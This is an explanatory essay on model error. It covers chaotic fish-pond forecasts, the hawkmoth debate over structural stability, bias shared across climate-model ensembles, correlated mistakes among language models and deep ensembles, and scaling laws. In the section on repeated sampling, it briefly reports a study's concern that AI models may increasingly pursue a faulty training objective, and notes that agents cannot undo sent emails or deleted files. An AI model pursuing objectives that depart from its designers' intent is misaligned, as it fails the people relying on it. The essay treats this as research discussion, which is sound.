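Data assimilation can keep a wrong model's estimate of the present close to reality. But a forecast runs without new observations, and in some systems even tiny errors grow quickly. Weather forecasters handle errors in the starting state by issuing probabilities instead of single values. A group of philosophers and statisticians, mostly at the London School of Economics, argues that these probabilities can be seriously misleading if the model's form is even slightly wrong.

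### Many starting states instead of one

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states lead to very different later states. This is the butterfly effect, or sensitive dependence on initial conditions. If errors double every day, an error of a thousandth of the possible range grows to the whole range in ten days. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately delays this by only about three days.

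Forecasters usually handle uncertainty about the starting state with an initial-condition ensemble. They draw many starting states that fit the measurements, run the model from each, and count the outcomes. If 300 of 1,000 runs end in rain, the forecast is a 30 per cent chance of rain. If the model is right and the starting states represent the real uncertainty, nobody with the same information could make a better forecast.

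### The fish pond

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, asked what happens when the model is slightly wrong. Their example is an imaginary pond in which $r_t$ is the number of fish in week $t$, as a share of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster's model is the logistic map, a standard example of chaos:

$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t)$$

The real population follows a slightly different map, which simplifies to

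$$r_{t+1} = y_t - \frac{\varepsilon}{5}\,y_t(1-y_t), \qquad y_t = 4r_t(1-r_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the model's prediction for the next week. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the model's error after one week is at most 0.005.

(A related paper, Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, prints the true map as the logistic map times $(1-\varepsilon) + \frac45\varepsilon(r^2 - r + 1)$. That formula gives a largest error of 0.04. Factoring the 2014 version shows that the last bracket should be $1 + r - r^2$, which gives the 0.005 that both papers report.)

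The table shows what an error in the starting value and an error in the map each do to a single run.

| Week | Model from 0.200 | Model from 0.201 | True population from 0.200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.642 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.837 | 0.790 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.896 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.129 | 0.931 |

By week 8, all three differ. The size of the error depends on the starting value, and when that value is 0.3, the model is off by only 0.10 that week.

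Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting values through both maps and sorted the results into 32 equal bins. The two distributions overlapped well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight. At week eight, the true map's ensemble still gave a good forecast of the population, while the model's ensemble put nearly all its probability on the wrong values. By week 16 the two distributions looked similar again, because the starting values no longer affected either one.

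To check that this wasn't bad luck, they repeated the calculation from 2,048 random starting points. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which in this set-up runs from 0 to about 10.4, to measure how much the two forecasts disagreed. In week 8 the forecasts agreed in about a quarter of cases. In almost half, the divergence was 7 or more, compared with 8.2 in the original example. In the related paper's looser description of 2,047 repeats, about a third diverged as badly as the example, a third diverged less dramatically, and a third stayed fairly close.

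### Betting against the model

The four-week forecasts look good on a chart, so Frigg and colleagues tested them with an imaginary casino. Gamblers bet on which bin the population will be in four weeks later, and each pound staked on the correct bin pays one pound divided by the model's probability for that bin. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and have no information that the casino lacks. One bets a tenth of his wealth on outcomes the model gives a probability above 1/2, another on those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to outcomes below 1/256.

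After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine gamblers had increased their money at least tenfold, and the other two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1,000,000 and tried all 2,048 starting distributions. In most runs the casino went bankrupt within a few rounds, and in the longest it lasted 40. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues report that such gamblers make no consistently huge gains in the control case, where the casino's model is correct.

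The gamblers profit because the payouts are lopsided. On average, a pound staked on an outcome returns the true probability divided by the model's. If the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an outcome that happens one time in ten, each pound returns £100 on average. If the model's probability is too high, the gambler can lose only the stake. The test is therefore very sensitive to outcomes whose probability the model wrongly puts near zero, much as a few such observations can dominate a likelihood fit. Two distributions can look alike on a chart and still give these outcomes probabilities that differ by a large factor.

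Frigg and colleagues suggest that the casino should never set odds using a probability below some floor. A floor of 0.05 left two gamblers winning, 0.1 left one, and 0.2 left none. The resulting numbers are no longer probabilities, because they can add up to more than 1. With a floor of 0.2, for example, an event and its opposite might get 0.95 and 0.2. They consider using a floor the right attitude for someone who knows the model is wrong, not just a way to avoid bankruptcy. But an insurer using a floor of 0.2 could no longer distinguish a one-in-ten flood from a one-in-a-thousand flood.

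### Why the forecasts separate

In the pond, small errors double each week on average, whatever caused them. A starting error of 0.001 can grow to about 0.26 by week 8, and an error of 0.005 that the model makes in the first week can grow to about 0.64. The same chaos amplifies both errors, so the important difference between them is their size.

A different starting value can even cancel the model's error. If we start the model at 0.19807 instead of 0.2, it stays within 0.002 of the true population in every one of the eight weeks. Every true path has a starting value like this. We can find it by starting from the true population in the last week and running the model backwards, choosing at each step whichever of the two possible earlier values is on the same side of 0.5 as the true value. Running backwards halves errors (in suitable units) instead of doubling them, so some run of the model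 stays within about 0.005 of the truth over any number of weeks.

The forecast therefore depends on whether the ensemble is wide enough to include such a run. If the starting values are centred on 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.0005, the run from 0.19807 is almost four standard deviations from the centre, and 1,024 draws will probably miss it. With a standard deviation of 0.005, many members start near it. The ensemble in the demonstration must have had a spread of roughly 0.001 or less, because otherwise the forecast would have filled most of the range by week 8.

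Widening the ensemble to a standard deviation of 0.005 makes the forecast nearly useless by week 8, while the narrow ensemble's forecast looks informative until about week 11. During those extra weeks, though, the narrow forecast would often assign high probability to the wrong outcomes. Frigg and colleagues distinguish uninformative forecasts from misleading ones, and widening the ensemble replaces a misleading forecast with an uninformative one. In data-assimilation terms, the original ensemble ran with $Q = 0$, meaning it made no allowance for model error. Adding a random perturbation to each run every week, about as large as the model's one-week error, would have much the same effect as starting with a wider ensemble.

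To choose the size of the push, the forecaster has to know roughly how large the model's error is. This is easy to measure at the pond, where the model's one-week forecasts are too high by about 0.0025 on average. If the fish counts are accurate to 0.0005, twenty weeks of forecasts and outcomes should show the bias clearly.

Frigg and colleagues consider the suggestion that we could simply ignore the probabilities when they are misleading. They reply that, outside a thought experiment, we can't tell when that is. This reply is weaker for systems that keep returning to similar states, as the pond does and the weather does to some extent, and a footnote in their paper allows that such systems may be an exception. A casino that kept records would notice that outcomes it had given a probability of 1 in 1,000 were happening far too often, but nobody can keep such a record for the climate of 2080.

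### The hawkmoth argument

The demonstration concerns one map, but the group's conclusion covers nonlinear models in general. They call the problem the hawkmoth effect. Thompson and Smith, in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, describe it as sensitivity to a model's mathematical structure, by analogy with the butterfly effect's sensitivity to the starting state. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, sets out the argument in steps, which go roughly as follows:

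1. Climate models have structural error.
2. Structural stability is not the general rule among systems of this kind, so we shouldn't expect climate models to have it.
3. If a model has structural error and lacks structural stability, some of its predictions can be misleading and unfit for decisions.

Frigg and colleagues use a similar argument to conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should first argue that it is structurally stable. They acknowledge that they know of no rigorous proof that probability forecasts from nearby models generally drift apart, and they offer a plausibility argument for this claim instead.

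Structural stability has an exact definition. A map $f$ is structurally stable if every map $g$ close enough to it behaves in qualitatively the same way. This means that there is a continuous relabelling $h$ of the states, with a continuous inverse, for which

$$h(f(x)) = g(h(x))$$

for every state $x$. The relabelling turns each run of $f$ into a run of $g$. "Close" here usually means that the two maps have similar values and similar slopes.

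The definition pairs the run of $f$ from $x$ with the run of $g$ from $h(x)$, which is generally a different starting state. In the pond, such a relabelling exists between the true map and the model, and it sends 0.2 to about 0.1981. Both maps rise from 0 to 1 at $r = 0.5$ and fall back to 0, and standard results on maps of this shape imply that the relabelling exists. The model and the true map are therefore equivalent in the sense that structural stability requires, but the narrow ensemble still fails.

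The model and the truth are qualitatively the same, so the demonstration can't illustrate what happens when structural stability is missing, which is a problem for the argument. A proof of structural stability would not make a forecast reliable either. Some chaotic systems are structurally stable, and even in those, a slightly wrong model started from the true state will diverge from the truth.

### What the stability theorems establish

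In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018) accept that models have structural errors and that these sometimes do more damage than errors in the starting state. But they deny that mathematics shows that this is normal, and they deny that a lack of structural stability by itself makes a forecast unreliable.

Nabergall and colleagues' main objection is that the definition of structural instability doesn't specify how many nearby systems differ, how large the resulting errors are or how quickly they appear. A system is structurally unstable if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains at least one system that behaves in a qualitatively different way. Chaos in the usual sense is a much stronger condition, under which almost all nearby starting states lead far away exponentially fast. Nabergall and colleagues give the solar system as an example of a structurally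 unstable system whose models still predict very well.

They also argue that these theorems don't apply to the logistic map, because the theorems concern maps where each state has only one possible predecessor. In the logistic map, 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. If we extend the definition of stability to all maps, even a map that sends every state to the same constant is unstable, even though it is easy to predict.

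The claim that structural stability is rare rests largely on a theorem that Smale proved in 1966. He found an open region of systems on a four-dimensional space that contains no structurally stable system. Systems inside that region can't be approximated by structurally stable ones, so we can't assume stability in general. But the theorem doesn't show that most systems are unstable, because the space of all systems has infinitely many dimensions and no natural way to measure what share of it a region takes up. Nabergall and colleagues draw a comparison with the fractions on the number line, which come arbitrarily close to every number even though a number picked at random has zero probability of being a fraction.

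Lam agrees that "most" is the wrong word, but he defends the weaker claim that we should not expect a climate model to be structurally stable without further reason, since structural stability fails throughout some regions. That seems right, though it gives no probability that a particular model is affected. Proving that a full climate model is or is not structurally stable looks infeasible because the model has far too many dimensions.

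### Whether the pond is typical

Nabergall and colleagues also object that the demonstration uses too weak a test of whether two models are close, namely a small one-step error. They prove that we can mix any bounded map into the logistic map and keep the one-step error below any limit we choose by giving the added map a small enough weight. It should not be surprising, then, that some nearby map gives bad forecasts. They also plot the pond's alteration for $r$ between −2 and 3, where it becomes very large.

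The plot is weak evidence, since the population always stays between 0 and 1. The proof is a good reason to be careful with the word "close", but it doesn't make the pond an unusual case. The doubling causes the harm, so almost any change that shifts the map by a few thousandths each week would have a similar effect, and the group didn't need to find a particularly harmful one.

The narrow ensemble is a more questionable part of the design. It assumes that the forecaster knows the starting population more precisely than the model can predict one week ahead, and it does not allow for the model's error. How often real forecasts are in that position is an empirical question, but Nabergall and colleagues give some examples. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the United States in 2012, ECMWF's ensemble accurately predicted landfall in New York, while the American ensemble predicted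 that the storm would head out to sea. Both ensembles allowed for uncertainty about the starting state, but the difference between the models mattered more.

They also say that the errors that grow most in weather forecasts generally come from the model's structure. Their evidence is that forecasts have improved faster than better starting data alone would explain. But they also report that, in modellers' experience, most small changes to a climate model leave its overall behaviour much the same. Their example is retuning parameters, which is weak evidence about structural error because it doesn't change the model's form.

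### The reply, and a weaker standard

In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) defend their argument against the criticisms by Winsberg and his co-workers. Their central claim is that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error places in-principle limits on its ability to produce probabilities that are fit for decisions. This is more cautious than the 2014 paper's central claim that the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model compromises its probability forecasts. Someone could accept the 2022 claim and still ask how many working models are structurally unstable, and whether the limits matter at the time scale of the forecast.

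Lam defends the relevance of stability against Nabergall and colleagues, arguing that a difference in qualitative behaviour can matter for a decision even when nobody can say how fast it grows. For example, if the real climate has a tipping point that the model lacks, the model's projections may be useless for some purposes. But he also rejects the demand that climate models be structurally stable before anyone relies on them, since that might disqualify most of them. He prefers a standard that goes back to a 1983 textbook by Guckenheimer and Holmes, under which only the properties of a model that survive small changes to it should be trusted. Lam also points to work on climate models with random disturbances, where researchers expect some added noise to make the results more stable. The random pushes in the pond are based on a similar idea.

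The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that models have structural errors and that these errors can ruin some forecasts. They disagree about whether theorems on structural stability show how common the problem is, and therefore about which side has the burden of proof.

Measurements could settle whether a small structural error ruins a particular forecast, but a theorem is unlikely to. A forecaster can run one model from two slightly different starting states, run two plausible models from the same state, and compare how far apart each pair is after a given time. If the runs from different models are further apart, an ensemble that varies only the starting state is too narrow at that range. Where outcomes are available, the forecaster can also check whether events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. Lam cites Hawkins and Sutton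 (2009), who made the first kind of comparison for average surface temperature over a decade and found that differences between climate models tend to outweigh the climate's natural variability as the forecast extends further ahead.

Frigg and his co-authors apply their argument to the UK Climate Projections, which gave, for instance, a probability of 0.5 that rainfall in London would fall by 20 to 30 per cent by 2080. Nobody can yet compare that figure with outcomes, but modellers can represent clouds, for example, in several physically reasonable ways and see how much the probability changes. If it changes a lot, the figure is too precise to plan around, while a small change gives the figure some support, but only with respect to the alternatives the modellers thought to try.

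## What combining several models can and cannot correct

Modellers can also build an ensemble from different models when they can't be sure that any one of them is right. Combining the models reduces errors that differ between members, and can even reduce structural errors if the members err in opposite directions. No amount of averaging removes an error that all the members share, and the differences between their predictions do not reveal it.

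### What each kind of ensemble varies

The spread of an ensemble reflects only the things that somebody chose to vary.

| Ensemble | What differs between members | What the spread can show | What all members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-condition | Starting state | Effect of an uncertain starting state | Form and parameters |
| Perturbed-parameter | Parameter values | Effect of uncertain parameters | Form |
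| Stochastic | Random terms at each step | Effect of the model error that the modellers assumed | The other equations and the rule for the random terms |
| Multi-model | Whole models | Differences between the forms people have built | Common theory, code and data |
| Deep | Random seeds in training | Randomness of training | Architecture and training data |
| Repeated sampling | Random choices while producing an answer | Inconsistency of one trained model | The trained model |

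Yang and colleagues' 100 climate-model runs were a perturbed-parameter ensemble. The runs failed to match two of the observed averages together, as one would expect if the error were in equations they all shared.

A stochastic ensemble adds random terms to represent processes too small or too fast for the model to resolve. If those terms average to zero, they cannot represent a steady effect that the model omits, such as the drift in the basin.

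Only the multi-model ensemble varies the form of the model as a whole. *Ensemble modeling, uncertainty and robust predictions* (Parker, 2013) therefore treats perturbed-parameter and multi-model studies of the climate as investigations of different sources of uncertainty.

### The error of an average

Let $M$ models predict the same quantities, and write the error of model $i$ as $c + d_i$. The bias $c$ is the same for every model. The remainder $d_i$ averages zero over many predictions and has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two models' remainders have correlation $r$. The error of the average prediction is $c$ plus the mean of the $d_i$. The variance of that mean adds up $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances:

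$$\frac{1}{M^2}\left[M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\,r\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

The mean squared error of the average is therefore

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right) + c^2$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 0.6$, the variance part is 1 for a single model, 0.64 for ten models and 0.604 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.6. Ten models with uncorrelated errors would bring it down to 0.1, so the ten correlated models reduce the variance only about as much as one and a half independent ones would. The squared bias stays the same however many models are combined, so if $c = 0.5$, it always adds 0.25 to the error.

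The spread between members reflects only the part of the error that differs between them. Its expected variance is $\sigma^2(1-r)$, or 0.4 in this example. Someone who assumed the ten models were independent would divide 0.4 by ten, take the square root, and expect the average to have a typical error of 0.2, when it is actually 0.8 even with no bias.

Suppose the port collects tide tables from ten publishers, all of whom used the standard formula and calm-day readings. The tables agree to within a few centimetres. On the day of the storm all ten are wrong by two metres, and so is their average.

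### Why averages often beat single models

Climate modellers often find that the mean of many models matches observations better than a typical member does, and sometimes better than every member. Part of the reason is an identity that holds for each prediction. If the truth is $t$, the members predict $y_i$ and their average is $\bar y$, then

$$(\bar y - t)^2 = \frac1M\sum_i (y_i - t)^2 - \frac1M\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2$$

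The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus their spread. So the average's squared error can't exceed that of a typical member, taken as the mean, and for a given level of member accuracy it falls as the members disagree more. The best member can still beat the average. In the example with ten correlated models, a single model with a mean squared error of 0.5 would beat the average's 0.64. But often no model is best at everything, and an average that ranks second for both rainfall and temperature may have the lowest error overall.

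Averaging can also cancel structural errors. Take the parabola $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1, and suppose that one modeller predicts $x$, which is too high, and another predicts $x^3$, which is too low. Neither formula has a parameter to adjust, so all the error is structural:

| Prediction | Mean squared error between 0 and 1 | Value at $x = 2$ (truth: 4) |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.0333 | 2 |
| $x^3$ | 0.0095 | 8 |
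| Equal average | 0.0024 | 5 |

The average of the two formulas has a quarter of the error of the better one. Averaging helps here because the formulas are wrong in opposite directions. Averaging straight lines only produces another straight line, so an ensemble of a thousand lines cannot have an error below $1/180$, the minimum for a single line.

Diversity can therefore matter more than the quality of the individual members. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which choosing climate models by performance alone could give a worse ensemble mean than choosing them at random. The averaging formula shows how this can happen. If five models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average has an error variance of 0.68. If selection lowers each model's error variance to 0.9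 but favours similar models, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average's error variance rises to 0.76.

### Weights that settle on one wrong model

Combining models with unequal weights requires a rule for setting the weights, and the right rule depends on whether one of the candidate models is true. Bernardo and Smith (1994) call a problem closed if the true process is among the candidates, although nobody knows which one. They call it open if the truth is not among the candidates and nobody can write it down, which is the case for most practical problems. In a third case, which they call "complete", the analyst has a fuller model of the truth but works with simpler ones for convenience.

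Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its posterior probability. This is the natural rule in the closed case, where one of the candidates is true. In the open case, where none is, the weights behave like the posterior of any misspecified model. With enough data, they concentrate on the candidate with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, so the method ends up using one model instead of averaging several.

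Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend stacking instead, which looks for the mixture that predicts best. For each observation $y_i$, every model $M_k$ makes a prediction from the other observations, $y_{-i}$. The weights $w_k$ then maximise the average log score of the mixture:

$$\max_w \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \log \sum_{k} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

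Bayesian averaging asks which single model is most probable, while stacking scores the mixture itself, so it has no reason to choose only one.

In their example, the data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidates are bell curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. After 1,000 observations, the odds in favour of the curve at 3 over the curve at 4 are typically about $10^{43}$ to one, so the Bayesian average predicts a centre of 3. Stacking puts roughly 60 per cent of the weight on 3 and 40 per cent on 4, which moves the centre close to 3.4 and reduces the divergence from the truth to about a seventh. But the stacked mixture is about 11 per cent too wide, and no mixture of these eight curves equals the true one.

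Duplicates also distort Bayesian averaging. With 15 observations, the median odds for the curve at 3 over the curve at 4 are only about 4.5 to one, so listing the curve at 4 five times gives its copies more combined weight than the curve at 3. Yao and colleagues found that the Bayesian average got worse as they added copies, while stacking hardly changed.

In regression experiments with 15 relevant input variables, stacking did better than the alternatives when each candidate used just one variable, so that none was the true model. Bayesian averaging beat picking a single model, but that advantage disappeared as data accumulated. When one candidate did contain all 15 variables, almost all methods found it in large samples. Bayesian averaging was an exception, because its weights depend heavily on the priors for each model's parameters. In very small samples, stacking can't set weights reliably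 because its estimates of predictive accuracy are too noisy.

*A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that stacking approaches the best Bayesian decision in the M-complete case as the amount of data grows. The proof does not extend to the M-open case, where the kind of convergence it relies on is not defined.

Stacking weights depend on where the data came from, as do the parameters of a single wrong model. For the formulas $x$ and $x^3$, the weights with the smallest squared error between 0 and 1 put 34 per cent on $x$. They cut the error to 0.0005, far below that of the equal average, but at $x = 2$ they predict 5.9, which is further from the true value of 4 than the equal average's 5. If the data ran from 0 to 2, the best weight on $x$ would be 64 per cent. Yao and colleagues say they would ideally build one larger model that contains the candidates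 as special cases, and offer stacking for when that is too much work. For the parabola, somebody would still have to think of including $x^2$ in the larger model.

### How climate models are related

Once there are ten or so models, the value of $r$ matters more than their number. Climate science has studied $r$ for longer than most fields because its largest multi-model ensemble, from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), contains whatever simulations research groups around the world had the resources and interest to submit. Nobody designed this ensemble to sample the possible forms of a climate model, and researchers call it an "ensemble of opportunity".

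Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by the patterns of temperature and rainfall in their output. Models from the same institution had similar patterns, as did models that used versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. A follow-up on the next generation, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that the new models agreed better with observations and that the poorest models were gone. Most of the new models remained closely tied to their predecessors, and some were also linked to other models through exchanges of ideas and code.

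Modelling groups also share literature, evaluation data and ways of representing processes that the grid cannot resolve. As Abramowitz and colleagues report, Boé (2018) counted how many of four major components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) each pair of models shared. Sharing even one identical component made two models' results measurably more alike. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, estimates that the few dozen models in use are effectively perhaps a dozen independent ones.

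As Abramowitz and colleagues note, models should agree wherever observations settle how a process works. They should all use the same laws of motion, for example. Independence is useful where the evidence leaves room for different representations. It is hard to measure from output alone, since two models can reach similar results through different mechanisms.

### What agreement between models shows

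The argument for trusting agreement goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose voters answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.6, the majority of 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if $p$ is 0.45, the figures are 37 and 16 per cent, so adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

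Parker explains how a small shared bias can make climate models less than 50 per cent likely to be right. Suppose rainfall in a region will rise by 1 per cent. If the models share a bias of −2 percentage points and their projections scatter around the biased value with a standard deviation of 2 points, each has only a 31 per cent chance of correctly projecting an increase. The risk is greatest when the true change is close to the threshold between two answers, and researchers cannot always identify these questions in advance.

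This helps explain why the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, is cautious. On its recent maps, a change counts as a robust signal if at least 80 per cent of models agree on its sign and at least 66 per cent show a change that is large compared with natural variability. The IPCC does not claim that such a signal is probably correct. For ranges of future warming, it has by default fitted a bell curve to the models' projections, taken the central 90 per cent, and called the result only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66 per cent. This treats the real uncertainty as about 1.7 times as wide as the spread. In the example with $r = 0.6$, the central 90 per cent of the spread would contain the truth about 80 per cent of the time, and with a shared bias of 1 only about half the time.

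Philosophers disagree about how much weight agreement deserves. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Parker considered several arguments that agreement among models indicates truth or justifies greater confidence, and found that none of them worked for the climate models of the time. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, denies that the models are to blame for this, arguing that agreement reliably indicates confirmation only when the hypotheses exclude each other, as "rainfall will rise" and "rainfall will fall" do. In another reply, which Parker summarises, he holds that one may assume models are right more often than not on yes-or-no questions, unless there is specific evidence against it. He reasons that the models' core comes from accepted physics and that their vetting would probably expose a tendency to give wrong answers.

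*Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015) defends agreement for a different purpose, which is to test a causal factor that the models share. Sharing the factor is not a defect in this case, because it is what is being tested. If models that share a factor such as greenhouse gases but differ in other respects repeatedly reproduce the observed warming, their success may support that factor as a cause.

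Parker has since described a more limited use for agreement, as evidence about the models' reliability. If twelve effectively independent models are each right 95 per cent of the time, at least eleven of them agree on 88 per cent of questions. If each is right half the time, that falls to 0.6 per cent. Regular near-unanimity is therefore strong evidence against middling reliability. But models that are right only 5 per cent of the time also reach near-unanimity on 88 per cent of questions, so distinguishing them from reliable models requires other evidence, such as simulations of past climate or an understanding of the physics.

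### Language models that make the same mistake

People who use language models often ask several and take the majority answer. To examine how different the models' mistakes are, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often a pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

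| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If they chose among wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those factors. On Helm, a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 per cent of the cases where both were wrong.

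Random choice is a low baseline for how often models should agree when they are wrong, because a good multiple-choice question contains tempting wrong answers. Mistakes in the answer key could also raise the measured agreement. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on an answer that it marks as false, which would make accurate models look more alike in their errors than they are. Even so, majority voting cannot correct a tempting mistake that the models share.

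The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes one that includes this. It samples five answers from each model and pairs them up. Among pairs with at least one wrong answer, the score is the share in which both are wrong in the same way. Two models that never fail on the same question would score zero.

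In a test on Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The vote counts all models equally, so unequal accuracy probably contributed to the gap, along with shared errors. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7 per cent of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the group knows the answer.

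Correlated errors also affect evaluations in which one language model grades another. Suppose the grader marks an answer correct when it matches its own. The grader is right on 80 per cent of questions, the graded model is right on 60 per cent, and both are wrong on 15 per cent. If they give the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both are wrong, the grading errors cancel and the measured accuracy is 60 per cent. If they do so in 60 per cent of those cases, the measured accuracy rises to 64 per cent. On the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated that of stronger ones. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of grader and graded model against known answers.

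They also simulated a labour market with 20 firms, each of which interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was around 20 per cent, about what five or six independent firms would produce. Some of the increase is presumably due to correct agreement about who fits the job.

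### What deep ensembles miss

A deep ensemble consists of neural networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the training data. The networks' average output is the prediction, and their disagreement is used to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Deep Learning* ranks deep ensembles among the best methods for estimating predictive uncertainty, but notes criticism of their theoretical basis and high memory use. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives a theoretical account, but it assumes that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true process.

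The parabola shows what can happen without that assumption. If we fit a straight line to the same points by least squares from a hundred random starts, we get the same line every time. The disagreement among the fits is zero, which suggests that nothing remains to be learned. But the fitted noise variance includes the misfit, so the ensemble's structural error appears as randomness in the world.

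Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman found the same pattern in real networks, in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. They trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but very noisy on the right. The networks all missed the oscillations in a similar way. On the left, the ensemble's estimate of noise was much too high and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was much too low.

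They attribute the failure to regularisation, which makes training favour simple functions to avoid overfitting. A network could in principle represent the curve, so this is a systematic error of the fitting procedure, not a structural error in the strict sense. Either way, the networks share the error, so we cannot detect it from their disagreement.

Jiménez and colleagues add that changing only the seeds also misses part of the estimation error. A different sample of training data would have produced different networks, but every member of the ensemble was trained on the same sample. Training each one on a resampled version of the data would capture some of that variation but would still not show the bias.

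### Asking one model many times

The cheapest ensemble is one language model that answers the same question repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, split the errors of such answers into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer to a question, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Separate samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed, so the averaging formula applies with $r = 0$ and a bias $c$ that depends on the question. Averaging $E$ samples should therefore divide the variance by $E$ and leave the bias unchanged.

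One test drew 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of answers in a group, and the bias didn't change. If a model gives the same answer to a question 60 per cent of the time, a large enough vote will nearly always choose that answer, whether it is right or wrong.

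Resampling can help more when variance accounts for a larger share of the error. Hägele and colleagues found that this share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. In one family of models, the share fell with model size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, although this second trend was noisy. They conclude that failures of very capable systems on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

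That conclusion is about proportions. If a model's squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, variance accounts for 90 per cent of the error, but the remaining 0.01 appears in every copy and every run. The tasks with the largest share of variance are also often the hardest to repeat. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually can't go back and try again.

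The measured bias also depends on the target the evaluator chose. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its designers wanted. They believe the objective was sound in the tasks they tested. Where the objective is faulty, they worry that its mismatch with the designers' intent will dominate as models improve, because greater capability reduces the other errors. Ten models trained on the same faulty objective would then agree, and a vote among them would return the unintended answer more reliably than any one of them does today.

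## Whether flexible learners and scale remove structural error

Most of the wrong models discussed so far have had rigid forms, such as a straight line or a sum of cosines. A large neural network is flexible enough to fit almost any relation between its inputs and outputs, so one might expect structural error to disappear once the network is big enough and has enough data.

### The case for yes

Universal approximation theorems from the late 1980s support this expectation. They show that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, provided the layer is wide enough.

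No straight line fits the parabola $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1 with a mean squared error below $1/180$. A common type of network computes a line with bends in it. With $k$ straight pieces of equal width, the smallest possible error is $1/(180k^4)$, so using ten pieces instead of one reduces it by a factor of ten thousand.

The evidence from practice is that the error of language models has fallen predictably as they have grown. The usual measure is the loss, the average of minus the log of the probability that a model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word). In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the losses of over 400 models:

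$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes $E$ as the irreducible error. The formula then resembles the three-part split of error from learning theory. The term $A/N^\alpha$ is the error that a network of $N$ parameters would still make with unlimited data, and $B/D^\beta$ is the error due to limited data.

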